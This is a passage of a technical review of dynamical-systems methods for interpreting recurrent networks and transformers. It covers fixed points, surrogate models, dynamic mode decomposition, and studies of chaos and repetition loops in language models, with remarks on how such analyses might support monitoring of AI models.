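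DSA also has practical difficulties. *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) points out that users have to tune how many earlier states DSA includes. A single comparison took Ostrow and colleagues between 30 seconds and a few minutes on a data-centre graphics processor, and comparing 240 networks with each other means comparing 28,680 pairs.

*Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version of DSA that needs less computation. It chooses the size of the fitted matrix automatically, by discarding components that look like noise, and uses faster ways to search for the rotation. It was about 15 times faster than DSA in tests on ring-shaped attractors, and about 100 times faster by one measurement, with similar results.

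Comparing only the eigenvalues of the two matrices takes less computation, but Behrad and colleagues found that this method had trouble separating two systems with the same eigenvalues but different eigenvectors. This is a failure only for some purposes. In the example with the distance of 0.38, the eigenvalues match, which gives the right answer about conjugacy. But monitoring also requires knowing which inputs a network keeps, and that depends on an eigenvector, the selection vector. DSA seems most useful for sorting a large collection of networks into groups, after which someone still has to look inside a few from each group.

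### One network, many tasks

Each network described so far did a single task, but a language model does many. In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained one network of 256 units on 20 tasks like those neuroscientists give monkeys, such as responding toward a stimulus, responding away from it, or remembering it through a delay. An extra input indicated which task to do.

Groups of units specialized during training. When the researchers silenced one group, the network got worse at particular tasks but could still do others. To some extent, the researchers could also add and subtract instructions. For example, the network could respond away from a remembered stimulus when it received the instruction for "respond away", plus the one for "respond after a delay", minus the one for "respond". So it had apparently learned parts that several tasks shared.

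Laura Driscoll, Krishna Shenoy and David Sussillo identified such parts in 2024, using 15 tasks from the same family. They searched for fixed points separately in each period of a task, such as the stimulus or the delay. Then they gradually changed the input from one task's instruction to another's and tracked the points. The two tasks use the same structure if the points shift smoothly and keep their arrangement, and different structures if points appear or vanish along the way.

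Driscoll and colleagues call the shared structures dynamical motifs, which include attractors, decision boundaries, and rotations. For example, a network reused one ring attractor for tasks that required remembering a direction. In networks whose units could only have positive activity, particular clusters of units implemented the motifs. Silencing a cluster impaired performance on the tasks that needed its motif, which confirms that the network uses these structures.

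Motifs also made learning faster. A network that already had the motifs for a new task could learn it quickly, even when the researchers froze the recurrent weights and trained only the new instruction. The ability would look new from outside but use existing motifs, so a monitor that recognized them might keep working after a model learned something new, whereas one tied to a list of tasks would need an update. But detecting a motif that many tasks share gives little information about which task the network is doing. A ring attractor that holds a direction is equally active whether the remembered direction is right or wrong.

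### A network that plans

The tasks in these studies last seconds and need only a few steps. Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. A recurrent network can learn to play it well by trial and error, without anyone programming it to plan. Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues reverse-engineered part of such a network in two papers, from 2024 and 2025.

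The network has three recurrent layers and runs each of them three times per move. Its hidden state is laid out like the board, with many numbers, called channels, for each square. In the first paper, probes trained on the hidden state could predict the network's moves up to about 50 steps ahead. Changing the state along the probes' directions changed what the network did, so the plan encoded there helped determine its moves. The plan improved over the first few steps of a level. The network sometimes walked in circles at the start, which gave it more time to compute before it pushed anything.

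The second paper explains how the plan forms. Certain channels stand for directions of movement, so a high value for "right" on a square means that a box there will be pushed right. The weights between these channels extend the plan square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. At an obstacle the values turn negative, and the same weights carry them back along the path, erasing its last steps so that another route can take over. This resembles backtracking in an ordinary search program.

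The team used probes, interventions on the hidden state, and direct inspection of the weights, and relied very little on fixed points. Searching for fixed points would have been an odd choice, since the input changes with every move and the interesting part is how a plan grows and gets corrected before the state settles. The result is still an account of dynamics because it explains how each hidden state leads to the next, though in terms of squares and moves instead of attractors and eigenvalues.

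The board also made the work much easier, because each part of the hidden state corresponds to a square and anyone can check a predicted push against the actual game. The parts of a language model's hidden state have no such correspondence, and there is no standard notation for many of the things a language model might plan.

A monitor built for one large model may therefore not work on another, or even on the same model from a different training run. The kinds of structure found in small networks are reasonable hypotheses about a large one, and fewer of those hypotheses will be wrong if larger networks do agree more closely. But anyone building a monitor would have to find the structures again in each model, perturb them to confirm that the model uses them, and test the monitor on unfamiliar inputs, since Turner's networks were hardest to tell apart on familiar ones.

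## Where linearization misleads, and simpler models that replace it

Fixed-point analysis holds a network's input constant, but in use the input keeps changing, and the network's state may spend little time near any fixed point. Each problem has a partial remedy, but some researchers go further and analyze a surrogate model instead of the network. The surrogate is a simpler dynamical system fitted to approximate how the network's state changes over time.

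### Inputs that never stop

A network that reads text receives a new word at every step, so the fixed points found at zero input may not be the ones that determine its behavior.

In the one-unit network h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + x(t)), the timing of the input determines which fixed points are useful for predicting behavior. With no input, the network stores a bit at 0.957 or −0.957. With x held at 1 or −1, its only fixed point is at about 0.995 or −0.995, respectively. If the input alternates between −1 and 1 and each value lasts ten steps, the state follows the input from one end to the other, and the zero-input fixed points are of little use. If the input changes at every step and the unit starts at 0.957, the state ends up moving between about 0.75 and 0.99. It never changes sign, because an input of −1 would have to last three steps to pull it below zero. In this case the zero-input analysis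 correctly predicts that the unit keeps its bit, while the fixed points for the actual inputs wrongly suggest that it switches.

When the input changes slowly, analysts can search for fixed points separately at each input value, as Sussillo and Barak did for their 51 sine waves. These input-dependent fixed points can change the explanation of a network. Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied a 100-unit network trained on the motion and colour task, holding the strength of the evidence constant within each trial. With the evidence switched off, they found a stable fixed point with one slow mode. With the evidence on, they found two stable points, one for each choice, and an unstable point between them that marks the boundary between the choices. The relevant evidence moves this boundary so that the starting state falls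 on the side of the correct choice.

They offer this as an alternative to the line-attractor account, but the two seem compatible, because the selection vector determines which evidence counts in both. A small constant input i shifts an unstable fixed point by −(s · i)/a along its growing mode, where a is the growth rate and s is the selection vector. Evidence for "right" therefore moves the boundary to the left, which leaves the starting state on the right-hand side.

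Linearizing around fixed points suits tasks with a few steady inputs. Marraffa and colleagues removed the noise from the evidence before their main analysis, then added it back as a small disturbance with no extreme values. Under such a disturbance, a fixed point becomes a moving reference path with the same stability. This isn't guaranteed when the input changes suddenly by a large amount. For a network that reads text, an analyst would need a separate fixed-point search for each word in the vocabulary, and no word lasts long enough for the state to settle. The sentiment studies avoided this by treating each word as a brief push away from the line of fixed points found with zero input.

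### Temporary growth that eigenvalues hide

If every eigenvalue of a linear rule has a magnitude below 1, every displacement eventually decays. But it may first grow a great deal. Take the matrix A with rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.9). Both its eigenvalues are 0.9, so we might expect a displacement to shrink to about 35% of its size in ten steps. Starting from (0, 1), however, the state after k steps is

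(5k × 0.9^(k−1), 0.9^k).

Its length is about 5.1 after one step, 16.4 after five, and 19.4 after both nine and ten. It then declines but does not fall below its starting length until step 55.

The growth occurs because the second unit feeds the first with a weight of 5, while the first does not feed back to the second. The first unit keeps accumulating the second's activity for as long as that activity lasts. The eigenvalues do not depend on this weight, so they would still be 0.9 if it were 500.

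We can see how this relates to modes by changing the matrix's lower right entry to 0.8. The eigenvectors are then (1, 0), with eigenvalue 0.9, and (−50, 1), with eigenvalue 0.8, and they point in nearly opposite directions. The state (0, 1) is the sum of 50 × (1, 0) and (−50, 1), two large parts that almost cancel. Both parts shrink at every step, but the second shrinks faster, so they cancel less and the state grows to about 13.5 by step six.

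Such temporary growth cannot happen with a symmetric matrix, because its eigenvectors are at right angles. But Mante's trained network needed an asymmetric Jacobian to select evidence by context, so analysts have to expect some temporary growth in networks of this kind.

To detect it, they can compute the largest singular value of A^k, which is the greatest factor by which k steps can magnify any state. This value is about 5.2 for A and about 19.4 for A¹⁰. The calculation also gives the starting direction that grows the most.

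Temporary growth can carry the state out of the region where the linear rule is accurate. If we pass each unit of the example through tanh, A is still the Jacobian at zero. Starting from (0, 0.05), the first unit peaks at about 0.59, but the linear rule predicts a rise to 0.97. A monitor that treated every growing displacement as a sign of instability would raise a false alarm here, since the state returns to zero by itself.

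### Computation away from fixed points

A linear rule with a single fixed point cannot describe how a state travels from one attractor to another. A network may also compute during this transition, as one of Turner's two-unit networks did.

One remedy is to compute the Jacobian at each state the network visits. In the one-unit network, a run from 0.1 to 0.94 takes five steps, with slopes of 1.92, 1.72, 1.19, 0.54 and 0.25. Multiplying them shows that a small error at the start is nearly four times as large after three steps and about half its original size after five. Neither number follows from the slopes at the fixed points, which are 2 and 0.17. But the calculation covers only this path, and a different input would require a new one.

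Krause, Cook and colleagues, in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, show how a small region on the state's path can determine the network's choice. They trained 100-unit networks on the motion and colour task, then rebuilt the weight matrix from a limited number of its principal components. With 60 components, one network chose correctly on two types of trial with opposite answers. Adding the 61st made it choose the same side on both. This component substantially changed the recurrent dynamics only in the region that the state crosses at the beginning of a trial, but the change sent the state toward the wrong choice on one type of trial, and nothing later in the trial corrected it.

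Krause and colleagues therefore looked for the parts of the weight matrix that matter along the network's own trajectories. At more than 100 states on these trajectories, they found the directions whose removal from the weights would change the next state the most, then combined them into one ranked list. The top 15 directions were enough to restore the original performance on the motion and colour task, compared with 88 principal components in their example network. A sine-wave task needed 29 directions, compared with 86 principal components. They used a lenient standard, counting performance as restored if the error was at most four times the original. Directions found from randomly chosen states worked much worse.

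This kind of analysis misses whatever the network does in regions that the sampled trajectories never reach, including regions it enters only on unfamiliar inputs.

### Line attractors that are only approximate

A theorem guarantees that, in some region around a fixed point, the network moves in qualitatively the same way as its linear approximation, provided that no mode is exactly on the border between growth and decay. A perfect line attractor violates this condition, because the mode along the line neither grows nor decays. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (Smith, Linderman and Sussillo, 2021) notes that this has not seemed to cause major problems in practice. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) explains why a memory can keep working after its line of fixed points has disappeared.

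They begin with two units that inhibit each other:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + max(0, 1 − x₂)

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + max(0, 1 − x₁)

Every state in which x₁ and x₂ are at least zero and add up to 1 is a fixed point. Together these states form a line attractor, with an eigenvalue of 0 along the line and −2 across it. Changing the strength of the inhibition by 1% in either direction eliminates this line of fixed points. If the inhibition is 1% stronger, the eigenvalue along the line becomes 0.01, the midpoint becomes a saddle, and every other state on the line drifts toward one of the ends. If it is 1% weaker, that eigenvalue becomes −0.01 and every state drifts to the middle.

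But the drift has a time constant of 100 units, while a state pushed off the line returns with a time constant of about half a unit. The network therefore still has a usable memory in a task that lasts ten units.

Ságodi and colleagues use a theorem by Neil Fenichel to show that this holds generally. The theorem covers lines with ends, closed rings and similar bounded shapes, as long as the pull toward the shape is clearly faster than any motion along it. After a small enough smooth change to the rule, a shape of the same kind remains. This shape, called a slow manifold, still attracts nearby states, but the state may move slowly along it. *Continua and persistence of periodic orbits in ensembles of oscillators* (2023) states the theorem formally and adds that the distance between the old and new shapes is at most proportional to the size of the change in the rule and its derivatives.

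The memory error also has a simple limit:

average error after time t ≤ t × v

where v is the highest speed anywhere on the manifold. In the example with 1% weaker inhibition, v is about 0.007. After ten units of time, the stored position has moved by at most 0.07 on a line 1.4 long, or 5%. Ságodi and colleagues also prove a converse: a change to the rule no larger than v is enough to turn the slow manifold back into a perfect attractor. So v measures how far a network is from the ideal.

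They tested this on networks trained to remember an angle, using vanilla networks, LSTMs and GRUs with 64 to 256 units. All the trained networks had a ring-shaped slow manifold. On most rings, stable points alternated with saddles, but the number of points varied widely. Over the 256 steps of the training task, the error stayed within the predicted limit. Over much longer times, the errors of networks with similar accuracy on the task diverged, because each stored angle drifted to the nearest stable point. Networks with more stable points ended up with smaller errors.

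The team analyzed only networks that had learned the task well, and they added noise during training, which favours solutions that pull the state back. Even so, the result helps with a problem in comparing networks by their fixed points. A network with four fixed points and one with twelve may store an angle in the same way, and the difference may not matter until long after the task ends.

### A network trained together with its linear approximation

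At each step, Sussillo and Barak approximated the network with the linear system for the nearest slow point. That system is not necessarily the best one, and errors build up from step to step. Smith and colleagues addressed both problems by training the network and its approximation at the same time.

Their surrogate is a switching linear system, which changes from one linear rule to another as its state moves. It has its own state a(t), and a small feedforward network E, called the expansion network, picks the point e(t) around which to linearize:

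e(t) = E(a(t−1))

a(t) − e(t) = J_rec (a(t−1) − e(t)) + J_inp (x(t) − x*)

Here x* is a reference input, usually zero, and both Jacobians are those of the original network, evaluated at e(t). Training reduces four quantities together: the original network's task error, the surrogate's task error, the distance between their states, and the distance e(t) moves when the network updates it. Reducing this last distance pushes e(t) toward a fixed or slow point.

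Given the network's inputs, the surrogate produces a complete trajectory and a fixed or slow point for every state. The team tested it on a 100-unit GRU that stored three bits and a 128-unit vanilla network that did the motion and colour task. They measured error as the distance between the true and approximate states, divided by the true state's length. The conventional method's errors grew so quickly that the team gave it the true state at every step and used it to predict only the next one. The surrogate ran on its own predictions for the whole 25-step trial, and its average error was still much lower on both tasks.

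However, training a GRU together with its surrogate can change how the GRU solves the task. A GRU trained alone stored the three bits at eight stable points with saddles between them. The GRU trained with the surrogate used eight points that were only marginally stable, with two or three eigenvalues very close to 1. This happened even when training started from the weights of a GRU already trained alone. On the motion and colour task, training with the surrogate hardly changed the solution.

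This is a serious drawback for monitoring an existing model, because the method would require retraining the model, and the explanation would then apply to the retrained version, not the original. A developer could accept the change and train a network to be easier to analyze, but Smith and colleagues tested this only on small networks.

The surrogate also has no random component, and it cannot represent a computation that doesn't break down into linear steps around fixed points. Its fit has therefore been suggested as a test of whether fixed-point analysis suits a given network. If the surrogate fits badly after proper training, the analysis is probably the wrong tool.

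### Low-rank networks fitted to recordings

Neuroscientists usually cannot retrain the system they study or read its equations, so they fit a surrogate to recordings. Pals and colleagues fit low-rank networks, whose activity follows a rule with only as many variables as the rank R of the weight matrix:

τ dz/dt = −z + Nᵀφ(Mz) + noise

where z is the reduced state, φ is the units' activation function, and M and N are matrices with one row per unit and R columns.

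The method fits a network to noisy recordings, using any known inputs. It simulates many possible trajectories in parallel, keeps those that best match each new observation, and adjusts the weights to make the recordings more probable. The fitted network can generate new activity, and its fixed points can be listed exactly if φ is piecewise linear.

Pals and colleagues used a model that includes random noise to fit a minute of EEG, a recording of electrical activity from 64 sensors on the scalp. Their model needed three dimensions and about 3,900 parameters, compared with 16 dimensions and about 18,000 parameters for a leading earlier method. Both matched the recording's frequencies with an error of 0.11. The earlier model had no noise, so it had to produce all the irregularity in the signal through complicated dynamics, whereas the new model can attribute some of it to noise.

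This makes the model simpler, but the fit cannot show whether the irregularity in the brain comes from chance or mechanism. The network generates activity that statistically resembles EEG but does not reproduce the particular minute that was recorded. Its noise has to lie in the same few directions as its recurrent activity, and it cannot represent a computation that needs more directions than its rank allows.

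A model can also fit well and still have the wrong dynamics. Jamkhandi and colleagues fitted networks to a simulated network driven by sine waves of different frequencies. In their low-rank networks, the imaginary parts of the eigenvalues grew with the frequency of the sine waves. The networks fitted without the low-rank constraint didn't recover this pattern.

### Spectral submanifolds

The slow modes at a fixed point span a line or plane through it, but trajectories usually bend away from that line or plane. A spectral submanifold is the smoothest curve or surface that is tangent to the line or plane at the fixed point and that the state never leaves once on it. Because it bends with the trajectories, it can extend far enough to include other fixed points and oscillations.

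Marraffa and colleagues compute the surface from simulated trajectories and the approximate location of one fixed point. They fit one polynomial to the shape of the surface and then another to the motion along it. The result is a short equation in one or two variables that replaces a network of any size, if the trajectories settle onto such a surface.

They tested the method on three networks:

| Task | Size of network | Variables in surrogate | Typical prediction error |
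|---|---|---|---|
| Motion and colour, evidence on | 100 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Sine waves | 100 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Remembering a direction | 256 | 2 | 0.1 |

For sine waves, frequency is a better measure of the surrogate's accuracy than the error at each moment, which is misleadingly large. The surrogate oscillated at 1.92 Hz and the network at 1.91 Hz, so the two nearly identical oscillations would gradually drift out of step, making the error large.

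Driscoll and colleagues had found a ring attractor in the third network. In the surrogate, this ring has only one stable point and one unstable point, joined by two paths. Every remembered direction would therefore eventually drift to the stable point. The network can do its task only because the drift is slow, as the theory of slow manifolds predicts.

The surrogate leaves out whatever happens before the state reaches the surface, so it would miss temporary growth in the fast modes. It also needs a fixed point to start from, constant or slowly changing inputs, and small noise. All three of Marraffa and colleagues' networks did tasks that need only one or two variables, far fewer than a language model has to track. These results give limited support to their claim that the potential for reducing larger networks is "virtually unlimited".

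### Dynamic mode decomposition

The simplest surrogate is a single matrix. Dynamic mode decomposition takes a series of recorded states h(1), h(2), …, h(m) and finds the matrix A that makes

Σ ‖h(t+1) − A h(t)‖²

as small as possible, where the sum runs over all successive pairs. This is ordinary least squares, so it needs no training and no access to the network's equations. The eigenvalues of A then give the rates of growth, decay and rotation. Some proposed runtime detectors use the method because it is so cheap.

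For example, the two-unit network that selects motion moved through the states (0.3, 0.8), (0.3, 0.55) and (0.3, 0.425) after a pulse. Only one matrix takes the first state to the second and the second to the third, and its rows are (1, 0) and (½, ½). This matrix is the network's rule, so three states are enough to recover the line attractor and the selection vector.

The method does much worse on the one-unit network that stores a bit. The state rises from 0.1 through 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94. The single multiplier that best fits these values is about 1.27, which matches neither the slope of 2 at the unstable point nor the slope of 0.17 at the attractor. It predicts 0.32 after five steps instead of the actual 0.94, and then growth without limit.

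The justification for using one matrix on a nonlinear system goes back to the mathematician Bernard Koopman in 1931. Instead of following only the state, we can follow functions of the state, such as squares and products. Take the rule

x₁(t+1) = 0.9x₁(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.5x₂(t) + x₁(t)²

The square makes this rule nonlinear, but x₁² is simply multiplied by 0.81 at every step. If we track x₁, x₂ and x₁², each new value is a fixed linear combination of the old ones, so one 3 × 3 matrix describes the system exactly. Koopman showed that such a linear rule always exists if we allow infinitely many functions of the state. In practice, analysts choose a finite list, or add earlier states as dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) does, and hope that the list is nearly complete.

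For a network that stores a bit, no finite list of continuous functions that includes the state can follow an exactly linear rule. If a linear rule always settles, its final state varies continuously with the starting point, but this network settles at 0.957 from a start just above zero and at −0.957 from a start just below it. A linear approximation can still work well within the region that leads to one attractor, but it will fail near the boundary, where a monitor most needs to be accurate.

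A linear fit can also mislead if it ignores inputs. For the leaky unit whose inputs drove it through the states 1, 2 and 3, fitting a multiplier to the states alone gives 1.6. This suggests rapid growth, but without input the unit halves its state at each step. InputDSA avoids this error by also fitting the effect of the inputs.

### How to test a surrogate's mechanism

A surrogate can reproduce a network's activity and still misrepresent its cause. Suppose the one-unit network is resting at 0.957. The rule h(t+1) = ½h(t) + 0.48 (0.48 is rounded) rests at the same value. The network's recurrent connection holds its value up, whereas the surrogate relies on a constant input and would decay to zero without it. Recordings of the two at rest would be identical.

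Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2025) built the *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* to expose errors like this, and published an expanded account as *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* (2026). Many earlier tests used standard physics examples, such as the Lorenz system, a well-known model of chaos. These systems have known equations, but they usually perform no task and receive little or no external input. Versteeg and colleagues instead train networks on tasks, from storing one bit to a matching task with nearly chaotic dynamics, and simulate recordings of neurons driven by these networks. Researchers fit their surrogates to the recordings and compare the fitted surrogates with the networks' actual rules.

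The comparison has three parts. Reconstruction measures how well the surrogate reproduces activity it was not fitted to. Simplicity measures whether the surrogate has features that the real network lacks, by checking how well the network's true state predicts the surrogate's state. When the surrogate has to infer the inputs, input accuracy measures whether it inferred the right ones.

Choosing a surrogate by reconstruction alone can lead to the wrong model. Versteeg and colleagues report that surrogates with features the real network lacks often reconstruct activity better than surrogates without them, even on new data. In their illustration, a surrogate of a one-bit memory has an extra dimension. When the bit switches on and off again, the surrogate's state ends up in a different place from where it started, so the surrogate has a fixed point that the real network doesn't have.

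If a surrogate model gets the inputs wrong, an effect of the input can appear to come from the recurrent connections, or the reverse. This may have happened in the sine-wave experiment by Jamkhandi and colleagues. The simulated network appears to have kept the same recurrent weights throughout, and the driving frequency came from the input, though they present the match between eigenvalues and that frequency as a success. Their fitted networks had no separate input, so the weights had to account for the input's effect.

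Similarity measures also need testing. *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024) proposes two test cases to check whether these measures respond to the parts of a network's activity that carry out its computation.

Measuring simplicity and input accuracy requires knowledge of the true system, which nobody has for a brain. One substitute is to fit many surrogates independently and find the lowest complexity at which they agree, though they could all share the same error. By contrast, researchers studying an artificial network know its inputs and can set its state to any value, so they can apply the same perturbation to the network and the surrogate and compare their responses.

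A test that uses only small pushes would miss the error in the surrogate with the constant input. If we move the surrogate and the one-unit network from 0.957 to 0.3, both return to 0.957. If we move them to −0.3, the surrogate still returns to 0.957, but the network goes to −0.957.

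## Applying the method to transformers

Fixed-point analysis needs a rule that a network applies repeatedly to the same state, and a transformer has no obvious such rule. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap for using neuroscience to make AI safer, raises the objection that some of the most powerful tools for interpreting brains are for recurrent dynamical systems, "which don't have clear analogs in many popular AI systems".

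Mineault and colleagues point out that many of neuroscience's tools exist to cope with noisy, partial recordings, whereas AI researchers can read every activation. They still recommended trying dynamical systems analysis on AI models, because so few people had done so. Several groups have since tried it.

### Two candidates for time

A transformer keeps one vector for each token in its context and passes these vectors, called the residual stream, through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to each vector, and then a feedforward network adds the result of processing each vector separately. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. It picks one token, appends it to the context and runs again.

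Time could therefore mean the layers or the generated tokens. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes both as dynamical systems. Over layers, the rule is

r(ℓ+1) = r(ℓ) + f_ℓ(r(ℓ))

where r(ℓ) is the residual stream of all the tokens after ℓ layers. The trouble is the subscript on f, because every layer has its own weights. Layer 10 may leave a state unchanged, but layer 11 will usually move it. There are also only between 6 and about 100 steps, so it makes little sense to ask where the state eventually settles.

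Over generated tokens, the rule is

s(n+1) = (s(n), y(n+1))

where s(n) is the context and y(n+1) is the new token. The weights stay the same from step to step, but the context grows by one token each time and so never returns to an earlier state. Strictly speaking, there are no fixed points or cycles. A model that writes the same sentence forever is in a cycle only if we ignore everything except its recent text. Tokens are also discrete, so we cannot change a context by a tiny amount. We can slightly change the vectors inside the model, but the text stays the same until the change flips the choice of a token.

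The Lyapunov exponent, the standard measure of chaos, is the average rate at which a tiny difference between two states grows, taken over infinitely many steps. If it is positive and the states stay within bounds without repeating, the system is usually chaotic. Over L layers we can compute only a finite version,

(1/L) ln(|δ(L)| / |δ(0)|)

where δ is the difference between the two states. If a difference grows from 0.01 to 0.08 over 32 layers, this comes to about 0.065 per layer. But a positive value over so few steps does not establish chaos. The two-unit matrix with eigenvalues of 0.9, which magnified a state about 19 times in ten steps, would score 0.3 per step, although every displacement in that system eventually decays.

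| Concept | What remains over layers | What remains over generated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | A state that one particular layer leaves unchanged | A single token that the model keeps repeating |
| Attractor | Displaced states that move closer together by the last layer | A passage that the model keeps repeating |
| Lyapunov exponent | Growth rate over a fixed number of layers | Number of tokens until two runs first differ |
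| Linearization | Accurate near one state, with a different Jacobian at each layer | Possible for the vectors inside the model, but not for the choice of a token |

Geshkovski and colleagues proved that in transformers with a simplified form of attention, the vectors of different tokens cluster as depth grows. Farid tested this on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, using a measure of alignment that equals 1 when all the vectors point the same way. With random weights, alignment rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the twelve layers, as the theorem predicts. In the trained model, alignment started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87, so the theorem describes the trained model less well than the untrained one.

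Farid also surveyed about 200 papers and found none that examined saddle points or ghosts across layers, though these structures were important in small recurrent networks.

### The residual stream as a trajectory

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, followed the neuroscientists' approach most directly. They recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages. The stream at each token is a vector of 4,096 numbers, or units. Each of the model's 32 layers adds to the stream twice, so each trajectory has 64 points.

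Across the passages, a unit's values at two successive points were strongly correlated, typically above 0.8, even in the earliest layers. This is unsurprising, since each layer adds to the existing values rather than replacing them.

Fernando and Guitchounts then plotted each unit's value against its rate of change over the layers. The path circled 10.7 times on average, compared with about zero when they shuffled the layers. They interpret this as a sign of unstable periodic orbits. But a quantity rises when its rate of change is positive and falls when it is negative, so any smoothly fluctuating quantity will circle on such a plot. A smoothed random series would have been a stricter control than shuffled layers.

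In their most informative experiment, they moved the residual stream to points on a grid in the plane of its first two principal components and followed it through the later layers. If the normal path were an attractor, the state should have returned to it. The state recovered fairly well after displacements at layers 7, 15 and 23, but often ended up far away after displacements at the first and last layers. This does not match the paper's abstract and discussion, which locate the attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers.

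The experiment used a single prompt, a line from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The displaced states were unnatural because each consisted of the average state plus two components, without the information in the other 4,094 dimensions. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that such displacements may not show how a model responds to subtler changes. If the earlier tokens kept their original vectors, attention could also have copied the missing information back in, which would look like recovery even if the stream had no attractor. Fernando and Guitchounts measured the effect on the trajectory but did not test whether the model's predictions recovered.

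### One matrix for all the layers

In *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, Kayal and Dashti (2026) applied dynamic mode decomposition to the states at successive layers. For each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, they ran 100 questions through a model and fitted one matrix that predicts each layer's state from the previous layer's state. They did this for seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

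In Kayal and Dashti's main model, Qwen2.5-3B, the average prediction error was 18% of the length of the state vector. The matrix explained about 99% of the variance in most of the middle layers, almost none at the first step and 73% at the last. Most of this apparent success comes from the similarity of neighbouring layers. For five of the subjects, they also tried predicting that the state would not change at all, which gave an error of 24.5%. The matrix's error was 19.0%, so it does capture something more than that similarity.

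They then took the 50 strongest modes of each subject's matrix as its "fingerprint" and measured how closely the fingerprints of different subjects aligned. For 72% of subjects, the nearest neighbour belonged to the same broad category, such as the humanities, compared with 24% by chance. When they split a subject's questions in half and computed a fingerprint from each half, the two matched 97% of the time. Machine learning was among the nearest neighbours of computer security and econometrics, and Kayal and Dashti suggest the model may process these quantitative subjects similarly.

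It is also possible that the fingerprints reflect only where the states lie, not how they move. Questions about chemistry use different words from questions about law, so their average states probably differ too. Kayal and Dashti acknowledge that they did not compare their fingerprints with static descriptions such as these averages, or intervene on the modes to see whether the model uses them.

One of their own results favours the static explanation. With all 100 modes, the fingerprints matched categories just as well, at 72%. Together, the 100 modes span the space that contains the matrix's predictions, and this space is the same however we divide it into modes. Since neighbouring layers are so similar, it is probably close to the space the states occupy.

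### Small changes during generation

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, looked for chaos in the chains of thought of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. They made random changes, about as large as the rounding error in the model's arithmetic, to the vectors that represent the prompt. The model always chose the most probable token, so any difference between two runs had to come from these changes.

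In a textbook chaotic system, the distance between two nearby trajectories grows exponentially from the start. In about 90% of the pairs here, both runs at first produced identical text, and the distance between their internal states sometimes shrank. Then one run chose a different token, and the two quickly separated. Exponential curves fitted the distances poorly, so Jaca and colleagues recommend counting the tokens until the first difference.

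Near-ties between tokens could explain this pattern without chaos. Suppose the top two tokens have logits of 5.000 and 4.999. A change of 0.002 in one of them can flip the choice, and the two runs then continue from different texts. The difference between the runs only has to persist until the model reaches a close enough tie, and does not have to grow exponentially.

To test causally how the difference persists, the team limited attention to a window of recent tokens and varied the window's size. With a window of one token, the runs never diverged, because no information could pass from the prompt to later tokens. With very small windows, they diverged almost immediately. With medium windows, they stayed together, because the altered prompt dropped out of the window before any choice flipped. With large windows, they diverged after a delay. This is good evidence that attention carries the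 change forward, though attention is the only part of a transformer that can pass information between tokens.

Jaca and colleagues also made recurrence plots, which mark every pair of moments at which the state was nearly the same. The plots for the last layer contained many short diagonal lines, which appear when the state follows an earlier path for a while and then leaves it. Chaotic systems produce such lines, but so should text that reuses phrases. The team traced some of the more regular patterns to numbered lists and repeated templates in the output.

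Within a single pass through the layers, a small change grew quickly at first, levelled off, and shrank near the end. Jaca and colleagues compare this with later work by Fernando and Guitchounts, who found that the Jacobians of early layers are far from symmetric and those of late layers are nearly symmetric. The two findings are consistent, because asymmetric matrices can make a small change grow temporarily.

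### A score for organized activity

Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, borrowed two measures that neuroscientists use to tell waking brains from anaesthetized ones. One measures how long fluctuations in activity persist, and the other how much the synchrony between units varies over time. They combined the two into a score for GPT-2-medium, which has 345 million parameters, while it generated 256 tokens. There were five conditions with 15 runs each:

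| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompts that ask for reasoning | 0.41 |
| The same prompts, with noise added to some weights | 0.19 |
| The same prompts, with some attention heads removed | 0.17 |
| The same prompts, with very random sampling | −0.19 |
| Prompts that ask for repetition | −0.58 |

The abstract describes reasoning as consistently higher than the other conditions. But only one of the four comparisons, reasoning against random sampling, remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The statistics are also inconsistent. The reported averages and standard errors imply a t-statistic of about 7.9 for reasoning against repetition, but Ugail and Howard report 2.48.

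Ugail and Howard acknowledge that the text also differs between conditions in variety and repetitiveness, either of which could affect the score. Counting how often the output repeats itself might separate the conditions as well as the score does. GPT-2-medium is a weak reasoner, and they did not relate the score to the quality of its answers. Damaging the model changed its activity, but this cannot show that the measured properties help it reason.

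### Repetition loops

Farid studied a failure that is easier to define, in which a model gets stuck repeating a passage. He treats the loop as a well and random sampling as the noise that lets the model climb out. If the repeated token's logit exceeds that of its best competitor by Δ, the competitor's probability relative to the repeated token is

exp(−Δ/T)

where T is the sampling temperature, a setting that makes the choice of tokens more random. With N chances to escape, the model can expect about one escape when N exp(−Δ/T) = 1, which means T = Δ/ln N. For a gap of 5, that is a temperature of about 1.09 with 100 chances and 0.54 with 10,000.

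Physicists use the same formula for particles escaping from a well. In twelve GPT-2 loops, the measured dependence on temperature matched the gap to within 12%, but this agreement was nearly guaranteed because the formula follows from the softmax function. The less obvious findings are that the gap widens as the loop repeats, then levels off, and that larger models need a higher temperature to leave the same kind of loop.

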